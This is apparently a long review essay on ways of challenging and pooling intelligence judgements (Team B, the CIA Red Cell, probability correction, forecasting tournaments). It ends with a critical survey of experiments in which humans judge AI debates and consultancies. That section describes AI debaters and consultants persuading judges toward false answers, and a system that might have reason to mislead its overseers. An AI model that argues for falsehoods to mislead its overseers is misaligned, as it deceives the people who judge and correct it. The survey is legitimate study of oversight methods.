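Historians also disagree about how much Team B changed. Podvig believes it influenced later estimates of Soviet intentions. Garthoff considers its direct effect small and attributes the later changes in the weapons estimates to new evidence, including Soviet missile tests in 1977 and 1978. The official estimates did become too high. From 1978 to 1985, even the lowest figure in each year's forecast of Soviet warheads exceeded the number eventually deployed. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), Team B was the turning point between a decade of underestimates and a decade of overestimates. If Podvig is right about its influence, Team B helped replace one error with the other.

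### The dispute over how to judge the exercise

In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examined how the exercise had worked, without deciding who was right about the Soviet Union. The committee found outside review of the estimates legitimate, but concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the outcome on Soviet objectives. It also criticised the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate "prestigious and articulate" outsiders, and regretted that someone had leaked a one-sided account of the results to newspapers.

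Three senators added separate views. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought a one-sided team was reasonable because its purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading. He wrote that a similar team in 1962 would have consisted of people who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead of the late 1950s. The example is fair, since those sceptics were right, but it works only because Moynihan knew which way the estimators had erred. The organisers of a challenge usually don't know that.

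Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of opposing estimates without asking which is accurate. Soviet records support his objection, though not in the way he expected. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had praised the two technical teams for their constructive contribution and their exchanges with the agencies' experts. Yet in the following years the official estimate of the accuracy of the first Soviet multiple-warhead missiles went from 470 metres to 400, when the true figure was at least 650. The discussions, which both sides found rewarding, did not prevent that revision, whatever its cause.

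In 2005 the presidential commission on the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons wanted contrarian groups "licensed to be troublesome". It said they should not just take a harder line, a flaw it saw in Team B. Heuer recommended structured debate but disliked the name "Team A/Team B" because it reminded him of "entrenched warfare between long-term adversaries".

### The CIA's Red Cell

According to the blog Isegoria, the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA's director, George Tenet, decided to gather a group of contrarian thinkers, which became the Red Cell. His instructions were "Tell me things others don't and make [senior officials] feel uncomfortable". The next morning the senior CIA official Jami Miscik and two senior analysts set up the group, which has remained a semi-independent unit within the agency.

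The cell was small and drew mainly on the CIA's own analysts. Clement writes, in an article on early efforts to integrate the US agencies, that the cell began with terrorist threats and later covered most regions and subjects, and that some analysts from other agencies served temporary tours. The cell sought people willing to take their analysis "to a whole new zip code", according to CyberWire's *The Red Cell*, the notes to a podcast with former member Mark Henshaw.

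The cell wrote its papers to provoke thought and told readers not to treat them as authoritative assessments. Two declassified examples date from March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, and consider what might happen if Saddam Hussein accepted exile. One is numbered 107. If the numbering started at one, the cell had issued about six reports a month in its first year and a half. At that pace, it could raise many possibilities but not investigate each one deeply, which suited its purpose.

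Clement credits the cell with an important role in challenging assumptions and offering other perspectives. This is an informed opinion about the cell's work, not its effects. No published outside review appears to have traced how often its papers changed an assessment or a policy, or whether those changes were for the better. The cell was a year old in October 2002, when the agencies wrongly stated that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. That error shows that having a red cell does not guarantee a serious challenge to a particular judgement. It does not prove that the cell failed, because the public record does not show whether the cell examined the question or who would have listened.

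### Why case histories cannot measure the benefit

None of these cases has a comparison group. Team A and Team B came closest, since they worked from the same intelligence in the same year. But the organisers picked one team for its views, and a single exercise cannot separate the effect of competition from that of choosing those ten people. For the Red Cell, there is no matching set of topics it did not cover.

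The timing also makes new units look more effective than they are. Agencies usually create them after a disaster, and disasters are rare. If a major surprise occurs on average once in ten years, an office that does nothing still has about a 60 per cent chance of getting through its first five years without one, and its founders may well credit the office for the absence of surprises.

Selective memory and secrecy also make the dissenters' record harder to judge. People remember the dissenter who was right before a war and forget the ones who predicted wars that never came. An agency can declassify a prescient memo and leave mistaken ones in the archive. Most of the evidence about failure is also secret, so outsiders cannot count how many dissenters were right or wrong.

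Accuracy scores would not be enough to evaluate a unit like the Red Cell, because a paper on an unlikely event can be useful even if the event never happens. It might lead an official to prepare an evacuation plan or an analyst to request new satellite photographs. However, a unit that wants to avoid evaluation can conveniently make "provoking thought" its aim, then claim that almost any paper achieved it. An agency could record what readers believed and planned before each paper, then check afterwards whether either had changed.

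No controlled study of red teams making intelligence judgements appears to have been published. The nearest substitute is the experiments on assigned dissent, but they lasted hours and used small groups outside any institution. An agency could run its own trial by randomly choosing which draft estimates go to a red cell, then scoring all of them when the answers become known. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 70 to 90 per cent correct, it would need about 60 estimates in each group. A large agency could collect that many in a few years, but smaller improvements would take much longer to detect.

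### What participants think a challenge needs

Former officials and reviewers agree fairly well on what makes a challenge useful, although their advice rests on experience rather than tests. They often mention access to information. Team B saw the same secret material as the official estimators, so nobody could dismiss its report as uninformed. Shryock, by contrast, thought a challenger should avoid reading every report. These positions are compatible if the challenger may see anything but does not follow the daily reports, and so comes to the evidence later and with fewer habits of thought.

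Independence protects challengers from the managers whose work they criticize. The managers in 1974 wanted to keep dissent inside their own offices, where they could control it. The Red Cell's position seems a workable compromise because it sits inside the CIA, close to the evidence, but had a mandate from the director to make senior people uncomfortable.

A challenge also needs a customer who wants it. Tenet asked for the Red Cell and had it within a day, whereas Colby's initiative was studied for more than a year and ended without a decision. But a customer may wrongly want a challenge just to support an existing view. President Ford's advisers already believed the estimates were too mild, and they helped choose people who would say so. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence therefore recommended that outside panels represent a broad range of expert opinion and that whoever commissions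 them supervise them more strictly.

The remaining danger is that dissent becomes a ritual. Readers might soon have learned to skip the annex if, as Graham suggested, it had carried an artificial dissent to each estimate that passed unanimously year after year. Wilson's compromise limited this risk by reserving the advocate for a few papers where an error would have serious consequences. It also required a written report in the gravest cases, which would have let someone check later whether the advocate had been right and whether the drafters had answered the objection or merely noted it.

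## Correcting and averaging judgements after the analysis

The competing-hypotheses matrix, the devil's advocate and the red cell are all meant to change how analysts reason. Some psychologists propose instead using arithmetic to improve the probabilities analysts produce. After the trial with 50 British analysts, the researchers tried two such methods on the answers they had collected. One method corrects each analyst's probabilities so that they add up properly, and the other averages the probabilities of several analysts.

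### Making the probabilities add up

Suppose an analyst assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to four hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. The probabilities should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.2. The correction replaces them with the nearest set that sums to 1, which is 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. "Nearest" means the shortest straight-line distance when each set is treated as a point with four coordinates. Here that distance is √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.1, which also measures how incoherent the analyst's probabilities were.

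The correction improves accuracy for a geometrical reason. All sets of probabilities that sum to 1 lie on a flat surface, and so does the correct answer. Moving an estimate from off the surface to the nearest point on it brings the estimate closer to every point on the surface, including the correct one. For example, if an analyst gives three groups suspected of a bombing probabilities of 60, 40 and 30 per cent, the nearest coherent set is 50, 30 and 20 per cent. If the first group planted the bomb, the correction reduces the sum of the squared errors from 0.41 to 0.38, even though it lowers the probability given to that group.

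In the British trial, the correction reduced the mean absolute error by 35 per cent, from 0.23 to 0.15. It helped ACH users about twice as much as the control group, because their totals were more inflated. An even simpler method, dividing each figure by the analyst's total, reduced the error to 0.13. The researchers don't conclude that division is generally better, since the trial had only one problem with one set of correct probabilities. Neither method changes the order in which an analyst ranks the hypotheses, so if an analyst judged the wrong tribe most likely, it still has the highest probability afterwards.

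### Averaging real answers and random ones

Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 0.09, 61 per cent below its original level. Averaging far fewer analysts achieves most of this gain. Averages of two analysts beat single analysts significantly more often than not, and averages of three beat averages of two, but adding a fourth or fifth analyst made no significant difference.

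The researchers warn against crediting the wisdom of crowds for the drop in error, because the error fell by a similar amount when they put random numbers through the same procedure.

| Mean absolute error | Analysts' answers | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| After correction | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| After correction and averaging | 0.09 | about 0.14 |

The last figure for random answers follows from the trial's correct probabilities. Random answers favour no tribe, so their average approaches 25 per cent for each, which would give an error of about 0.14. Averaging removes extreme figures whatever their source. The analysts' error of 0.09 also looks less impressive because anyone could have achieved 0.10 by copying the tribes' shares of the population.

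Rank order is better evidence that the analysts knew something. The more analysts' answers the researchers averaged, the closer the result came to the correct order of the tribes, whereas averaging random answers did not improve the order. An agency that wants to know whether pooling draws out its analysts' knowledge should therefore look at the ranking and give little weight to the 61 per cent.

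The researchers also tried giving more weight to coherent analysts. Under their formula, someone who answered 50 per cent for all four tribes would count 8 per cent as much as someone whose figures summed to 1. This weighting did slightly worse than a plain average. It had worked well in an earlier study that used general-knowledge questions, perhaps because people who know the facts also tend to give coherent answers. In the tribes problem, everyone had the same facts. Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) found that such weighting can help but sometimes makes the pooled answer less accurate, especially when the weights are most unequal.

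Pooling also helps in judging the quality of process. The editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* reports that when Marcoci and colleagues had people rate intelligence reports against the official US standards, single raters were unreliable, and a dependable assessment required three or more.

### Independent and shared errors

Averaging works well when people make different mistakes. In the earlier example of the factory that may be making nerve gas, a defector's story reached the analysts in two separate reports, and counting it twice raised the probability of nerve gas from the correct 67 per cent to 80. If three analysts count the story once but misjudge other things, they might answer 55, 70 and 76. They are wrong by 8 points on average, but their errors cancel, and the mean of their answers is exactly 67. If all three also count the story twice, each answer rises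 by 13 points, to 68, 83 and 89, and the mean is 80, however many more analysts make the same mistake and average 80 themselves.

Real errors are usually partly shared. If each analyst's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two analysts have a correlation of ρ, then the error of an average of n analysts has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If σ is 20 points and errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging four analysts' judgements reduces the error to 10 points, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 2. If the correlation is only 0.25, averaging a hundred still leaves an error of about 10 points, no better than averaging four independent analysts. Correlated errors also limit what an overseer can gain by having several judges vote on an AI debate.

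Analysts in one office read the same reports and take the same courses, so some correlation between their judgements is hard to avoid. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* found that correlation among the cues advisers rely on is a central reason they agree. If so, an agency would gain more from a second analyst with different sources than from one who reads the same file.

In the experiment with three hypotheses and duplicated clues, Karvetski and colleagues obtained large gains in accuracy from correcting and averaging people's judgements, but the averages were more accurate before people used ACH than after. Karvetski and Mandel add that this gap widened as the groups grew. The gap would widen if ACH led many people into the same error, because averaging over a larger group reduces independent errors but not a shared one. An obvious candidate for the shared error is counting duplicated evidence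 twice, though the experiment did not isolate it as the cause. A technique can therefore look harmless when researchers score people individually and still reduce accuracy in an agency that pools their answers.

### Recalibrating cautious forecasts

Correction needs only one analyst's answers to one problem, whereas recalibration needs a record of past forecasts and their outcomes to show whether the forecasters are usually underconfident or overconfident. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that one intelligence unit made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts did well, giving the actual outcome a probability above 50 per cent in 94 per cent of the forecasts, but they were underconfident. Events they considered likely happened more often than their figures implied, and events they considered unlikely happened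 less often.

Mandel and Barnes then made every forecast more extreme with the formula

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ),

where f is the original probability, t is the new one and a sets the strength of the adjustment. They found that a value of 2.2 worked best. It turns 75 per cent into about 92 and 25 per cent into about 8, and leaves 50 where it is. The typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events occurred fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

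That gain is probably somewhat overstated, because Mandel and Barnes chose 2.2 to fit the same forecasts they then scored. An agency would have to set the value on old forecasts and apply it to new ones. Mandel and Barnes also tried a version that kept to the nine probabilities the unit actually used, and it did almost as well, with a gap of 4.6 points. But it changed every forecast of 90 per cent to 100, and few intelligence chiefs would want to tell a prime minister that a war was certain when the analysts had put it at 90 per cent.

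An agency must also check whether its forecasters are overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports that volunteers in a large US forecasting tournament had confidence that roughly matched their accuracy, though they were overconfident by about 3 per cent. Stretching their individual forecasts would have made the overconfidence worse.

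### Training and teams

Training works on the analysts rather than their output, but a lesson in probability can be very short. Mandel taught trainee analysts to draw branching trees that replace percentages with counts. This raised the share with fully consistent choices from 53 to 83 per cent. Suppose 1 per cent of the women who attend a screening have breast cancer, and the test detects 80 per cent of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6 per cent of women without cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Another 95 of the 990 women without cancer also test positive. A woman with a positive result therefore has an 8 in 103 chance of having cancer, or just under 8 per cent. In an older study, 95 out of 100 doctors gave a figure roughly ten times too high.

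The trainees' probabilities for two exclusive groups summed to 91 per cent on average before the lesson and 99 per cent after it. The worst performers improved most. But the two groups were equally large in every test problem, so the results cannot show whether the trainees had learned to use base rates, which most ACH users in the British trial ignored. The trainees took the second test straight after the lesson, but the benefit may last. In earlier experiments by other researchers, people taught with similar diagrams did as well five weeks to three months later as they had on the day.

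The largest body of evidence on training comes from the forecasting tournaments that the US research agency IARPA funded from 2011. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for political and economic events. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. Forecasters were more accurate if they had training in probabilistic reasoning, or if they worked in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons. The training included asking how often similar events had happened before and averaging multiple estimates. Teams did about 10 per cent better than individuals, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*. The Good Judgment Project, the university-based team that trained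 these forecasters and won the tournament, also put its top 2 per cent from the first year, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams.

Later analysis of the tournament data separated noise (random scatter in the forecasts) from bias (a consistent lean in one direction). The Good Judgment Project had designed training, teams and elite teams to reduce bias. All three reduced noise, but only teams reduced bias, and noise reduction accounted for about half of the gain in accuracy, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *The Secret Ingredients of Superforecasting*. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. More complex methods, such as prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast, also reduced bias and made better use of what the forecasters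 knew. These findings are consistent with the fact that a plain average cannot remove a bias everyone shares, whereas a teammate who knows something the others do not may persuade them to correct it.

These forecasters were volunteers of above-average intelligence and political knowledge, and they were not writing reports for ministers. Evidence from inside the agencies is more limited. Stastny and Lehner reported in 2018 that a classified prediction market had produced substantially more accurate forecasts than conventional analysis of the same questions. Mandel (2019), who had himself recommended such methods to the agencies, was somewhat sceptical of both the market's advantage and the claim that pooling had caused it. The causal claim is complicated because participants saw the pooled forecast as they went along, so they could learn from one another as well as cancel out one another's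 errors.

### Questions the arithmetic cannot supply

All these methods need a numerical judgement and a question with a definite answer. Even in the unit that Mandel and Barnes studied, which routinely used numbers, about 16 per cent of forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" that were too vague to convert into numbers. About 20 per cent of the numerical forecasts had outcomes too ambiguous to score. Nobody may ever be able to check a judgement about why a government acted as it did, or what a new weapon is for.

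Correcting and averaging judgements cannot add a hypothesis that nobody thought of, and correcting for coherence can hide the omission. Suppose an analyst gives three listed suspects a total of 70 per cent because she suspects that someone else is responsible. The correction would raise the three figures until they summed to 100, and the record would no longer show her doubt. Before applying the formula, someone has to ask whether the list is complete, using brainstorming, a red cell or the first step of ACH.

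Two recent proposals from RAND would combine the approaches. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, written with the forecasting platform Metaculus, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman argue that scenarios do not show which future is likelier, while crowd forecasts answer only narrow questions. They would have experts write scenarios, identify the forces behind each one and the signs that would reveal it, and turn those signs into questions for forecasters. For example, a scenario in which a neighbouring country prepares for war might lead to the question "Will it call up its reserves before June?" The experts would then incorporate the forecasts into the scenarios and re-examine their assumptions if an outcome surprised them.

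Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (May 2026) argue in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* that forecasting should supplement structured analytic techniques, including scenario planning and red-team analysis, rather than replace them. This may make the idea easier for agencies to accept. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, had already recommended writing probabilities and forecasts into the guidelines for analysts, and placing a forecasting platform in a central office such as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Yet Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) found in *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that the agencies had struggled to get crowd forecasts into their reports even after sponsoring the research for a decade.

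An agency that adds a new method while keeping every existing technique also keeps whatever errors those techniques introduce. If it uses both ACH and averaging, it could limit the effect of those errors by collecting each analyst's probabilities before anyone fills in a matrix, since participants' pooled answers were most accurate at that stage in the study by Karvetski and colleagues.

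## Experiments with human judges of AI debates

Averaging draws on what people already know, so it does little for people who must judge an AI system's work on a subject they know almost nothing about. Debate is meant to give them the information they lack. The AI researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, and their case depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell convincingly.

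### The first tests

Alicia Parrish and colleagues published the first tests in 2022, two experiments on hard reading-comprehension questions. One used single-turn debates and the other used two-turn debates, and neither kind helped people answer the questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) points out that these debates were short and that the participants lacked full access to the information.

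Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let debates run longer and used skilled people in place of AI systems. Two debaters argued over which of two answers to a question about a science-fiction story was correct. Both could read the whole story, which averaged about 28,000 characters, while the judge saw only the arguments and short quotations. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, so one round could reveal at most about 1.8 per cent of an average story. The judge could put questions to the debaters, gave a probability for each answer every round, and decided when to stop. The judge's score was

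log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability given to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge prolonged the debate. A judge who finished at 80 per cent on the correct answer after two extensions scored −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42, while one who finished at 5 per cent lost more than four points. The formula rewards judges for stating what they really believe, and the small charge for each round discourages them from continuing until they have seen most of the story.

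Judges chose the correct answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies, in which a single expert argued for one answer. Debates were also about a third shorter. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, there was no difference between debate and consultancy. The experiment was small and not fully controlled. Its 19 participants, who both debated and judged, included 12 students from New York University's debating team and 6 of the researchers, and consultancy was not added until four months after the debates began.

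Michael and colleagues also examined the judges' errors. The honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, and the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence in 52 per cent of the consultancy sessions they got wrong. The researchers inferred that with more skilful experts, debate would become more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

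Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested how the persuasiveness of language models affects the accuracy of judges. They made models more persuasive partly by having them write several arguments and keep the one most likely to win a judge's approval. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the more persuasive model was a consultant, advising the judge alone. This is the most encouraging result for debate, because it suggests that debate's advantage over a lone adviser could grow as AI systems improve at arguing. People who judged debates were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who had no such help.

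### How hiding the text affects the result

Judges in both experiments could not see the story. This information gap stands in for the difference in knowledge between a person and a more capable AI system. It is convenient for researchers because they know the correct answer and the judge has no way of working it out. In the New York experiment, judges began 91 per cent of debates by giving each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent.

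The gap also creates favourable conditions for debate. Almost anything true that the debaters reveal is new to the judge, who has no prior belief that debate could wrongly overturn or would have to correct. The software also marked genuine quotations, so a debater could quote selectively but could not pass off an invented quotation as real. Intelligence analysts rarely have evidence this certain, and someone overseeing an AI system may have to trust much of the evidence the system provides. When other researchers removed the gap in experiments with AI judges, debate no longer consistently beat asking the judge directly.

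The two most recent studies used topics on which judges already had opinions, so they can show whether a debate corrects mistaken beliefs and whether it leads judges to abandon correct ones.

### Judges with firm views on COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. They marked each claim true or false before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. The models could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judges could not look at the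 sources.

| Percentage correct | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

The abstract reports that debate helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2 points. That figure is the difference between their accuracy after debate and after consultancy, and about half of it arises because consultancy made them less accurate. Compared with the judges' initial beliefs, debate improved accuracy by 7 points in both camps. The apparent difference between the camps could also be due to chance (p = .13).

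The study tests bias less well than its design suggests, because mainstream and sceptical judges were almost equally accurate at the start. A judge's general outlook therefore had little to do with which claims they got wrong. For example, someone who trusts masks may wrongly reject the claim about cloth masks, while a sceptic may accept it for poor reasons.

The order of the sessions also favoured debate. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates for their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. These judges started only 2 points higher than the full group had, so they knew little more about the claims, but they had practice and may have weighed arguments more carefully. Some of the significance tests also overstate the certainty of the results. For instance, mainstream judges dropped a correct answer in 8.6 per cent of debates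 and 22.9 per cent of consultancies. The published test statistic for that difference matches a calculation that treats each session as if a different person had judged it, although each judge completed several.

The judges' confidence ratings were better after debate than after consultancy, but still not good. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge with the same accuracy who reported 70 per cent confidence every time would have scored about 0.21.

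The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgements of climate claims and reports that debate's advantage over consultancy ranged from 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The COVID-19 figure was 10, so the advantage on climate was evidently smaller.

### The effect of a consultant who is wrong half the time

In all of these comparisons, the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Michael and colleagues did this so that the consultant's position would give the judge no clue about which answer was right, as in a debate, where one side is always wrong. They also wanted to imitate a bad outcome of training AI systems on human ratings, in which a system learns to sound right whether or not it is. But they acknowledge that a real system may be right more than half the time.

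The results that Rahman and colleagues publish for correct and incorrect consultants show how much this matters. When the consultant was right, judges' accuracy rose from 62 to 84 per cent. When the consultant was wrong, it fell from 61 to 37 per cent. If judges would respond in the same way to a consultant who is right with probability q, their expected accuracy is

84q + 37(1 − q).

This gives about 60 per cent when q is one half, as in the experiment. It rises to 70 per cent, the accuracy judges achieved with debate, when q is about 0.7. Debate would lose the advantage it had in this study if the adviser were right more often than that. Judges might also trust an adviser more if they knew it was usually right, which would make them more accurate when the adviser was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

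In the consultancy sessions reported by Rahman and colleagues, judges changed their answer about 60 per cent of the time when the consultant contradicted them. They gave way to 75 per cent of the correct consultants and 51 per cent of the incorrect ones, so they could tell good arguments from bad to some extent but yielded too easily to both. These figures are evidence against Rahman and colleagues' own explanation that consultancy did poorly partly because judges resisted consultants who disagreed with them.

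### Ten unfamiliar scientific topics

Carro and colleagues published their study in October 2026. Each of its 507 participants (the groups in the published tables add up to 493) judged a single case, so no one was counted more than once. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and synthetic embryo models. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They differed from the judges in general knowledge, since neither debater had a hidden text to quote from.

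In Carro and colleagues' experiment, participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that can fly faster than sound. The researchers grouped participants by their answers rather than assigning them beliefs, and randomly removed some members of a group if it was too large. Each participant then chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it paid for research and gave up because such flights were not viable. Participants chose again after either reading a three-round debate on the two statements or questioning a consultant who defended one of them.

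Two further groups read a debate in the same way before discussing it with others. The table gives their answers before that discussion.

| Group | People | Correct before | Correct after | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Debate, later discussed with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 7 of 66 | 21 of 61 |
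| Debate, later discussed with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 14 of 53 | 18 of 52 |

The main result is that accuracy in the group of 92 rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, an increase that remained significant after correction for the many comparisons in the study (p = .028). It looks less impressive when compared with guessing, which would be right half the time. The group began below 50 per cent because 45 of its members held the wrong general belief, and 36 of those also chose the wrong specific statement. A debate that only confused everyone into guessing would therefore have raised accuracy to about 50 per cent. The final figure is 53 correct answers out of 92, and guessing would produce a result at least that far from half about one time in six.

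However, confusion would have changed correct answers as often as wrong ones, which is roughly what happened under consultancy. People who read the debate gave up 4 of their 38 correct answers and corrected 19 of their 54 wrong ones. Combining all three groups that read debates gives a more precise estimate. Of these 324 people, 157 (48 per cent) were right beforehand and 190 (59 per cent) afterwards, and guessing would rarely produce that many correct answers (p is about .002). Debate therefore seems to have helped, but by about 10 percentage points rather than 16.

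The evidence that debate beats consultancy is less firm. The debate group of 92 finished 9 points above the consultancy group, a gap that chance could easily produce (p ≈ .25). Their changes in accuracy differed more, by 19 points (p ≈ .03 before any correction), but the debate group had more room to improve. Consultancy clearly did worse on confidence, raising people's average from 57 to 73 out of 100 while their accuracy fell slightly.

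People who started with the wrong general belief gained most from debate, but they were still more often wrong than right. In the group of 92, their accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent, and it did not exceed 48 per cent in any condition. The gain is modest given how hard some of the false positions were to defend. The rules required a debater to keep to the general false belief, so the one defending the false statement about American policy argued that nobody can ban something that does not functionally exist, although the opponent could cite Concorde as a counterexample.

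The answer key may also have lowered judges' accuracy somewhat. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them. For example, they treated as true the general statement that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, which a well-informed judge could dispute, depending on what counts as an organ.

### Questions the debate did not cover

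A person who has learned something from a debate should also do better on related questions. To test this, Carro and colleagues had another 89 people read a debate and then answer a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent on the first question and 58.4 per cent on the second, which was not significantly better than chance.

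Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carried over, because 58.4 per cent is almost the same as the 57.6 per cent for people who answered the question actually debated. But the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, and neither figure differs reliably from 50 per cent. The researchers reached different conclusions about the two results mainly because they compared the first group with its own low starting point and the second with chance. The benefit may still have carried over, but it would take a larger experiment to show this.

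### Juries, votes and discussion

Several judges may do better than one, and Carro and colleagues tried both voting and discussion. For the voting, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three afterwards and counted their existing answers. Majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent. Giving more weight to confident voters raised it from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, the highest final figure for human judges in the study.

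Much of this increase of nearly 20 points comes from the way majorities work. If each of three independent judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

A majority vote of three independent judges is more accurate than a single judge when individual accuracy is above one half, and less accurate when it is below. If individual accuracy rises from 45 to 58 per cent, the accuracy of the majority rises from about 43 to 62 per cent, so a gain of 13 points for individuals becomes one of 19 for the groups. Part of that difference arises because voting lowers the starting figure. Adding two more judges after a debate raises accuracy by only about 4 points, from 58 to 62 per cent. The advantage of weighted over simple voting is smaller still, at 47 correct groups against 45.

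Confidence could be more useful for deciding which verdicts to accept. When people judged debates alone or before discussing them with others, verdicts given with confidence of at least 85 were right 75 per cent of the time. But these made up only 28 per cent of the verdicts, so an overseer who accepted only these would have to settle most questions in some other way. Khan and colleagues also found that debate stayed ahead of consultancy when they discarded less confident verdicts, at every cut-off they tried.

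Discussion after the debate did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. In groups of two to four people with a neutral coordinator, accuracy went from 63.0 per cent before the discussion to 62.2 per cent after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. An overseer who relied on the members' confidence would wrongly conclude that the discussion had helped. Among people who talked with two AI models instead, accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, a change well within the range of chance.

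The abstract also reports that in uniform panels, judges in the minority behaved as if wrong positions were more persuasive than right ones, but it does not mention that this finding concerns only AI judges. The panels consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each instructed to hold either the correct or the incorrect general belief. In panels of three, judges who alone held the correct view gave it up during discussion 25.8 per cent of the time, whereas those who alone held the wrong view corrected it 17.7 per cent of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 per cent.

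The pattern reversed when the panels mixed different models with different assigned personalities. In mixed panels of seven, correct minorities gave way 11.1 per cent of the time and incorrect ones 27.8 per cent. This fits the earlier point that a group gains little from members who share the same errors. However, the researchers changed the models and the personalities together, so either could be responsible. They acknowledge that the copies told to believe something false may have followed that instruction more firmly. In the human discussion groups, 6 of 127 people moved from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong, which gives no sign of the same problem among people.

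### Comparisons the studies leave out

The studies did not all compare debate with the same thing, and every comparison they chose leaves a question open.

| Study | Comparison | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Answering without a debate | Whether longer debates would have helped |
| Michael and colleagues | A consultant who is wrong half the time | Whether debate beats a mostly reliable adviser |
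| Khan and colleagues | An unaided answer, and consultancy | Whether debate helps judges who already hold beliefs on the subject |
| Rahman and colleagues | The judge's earlier answer, and consultancy | Whether ordinary reading would help as much |
| Carro and colleagues | The judge's earlier answer, and consultancy | Whether ordinary reading would help as much |

The last question matters because people who read a debate also spend several minutes learning about the subject. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues had a comparison group that read a plain article or simply thought again before answering a second time. A 2024 experiment by Li Shi and others, cited by Carro and colleagues, came closer by comparing a debate among several AI characters with a conventional presentation of search results. The debate did not change people's beliefs more than the search results did,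 though it offered some protection to people strongly inclined towards confirmation bias.

The studies of COVID-19 and unfamiliar science also did not measure how accurate judges would have been if they had accepted the AI system's own answer. On the ten scientific topics, AI models weaker than the debaters answered about 80 per cent of the questions correctly before reading any debate, when the researchers had given them no false beliefs. People who had read a debate answered 59 per cent correctly. They would have done better on these questions by accepting a weaker model's answer. That approach fails when the model has a reason to mislead, which is the case debate is designed for, but in these experiments the debaters argued for false answers only because the researchers had told them to.

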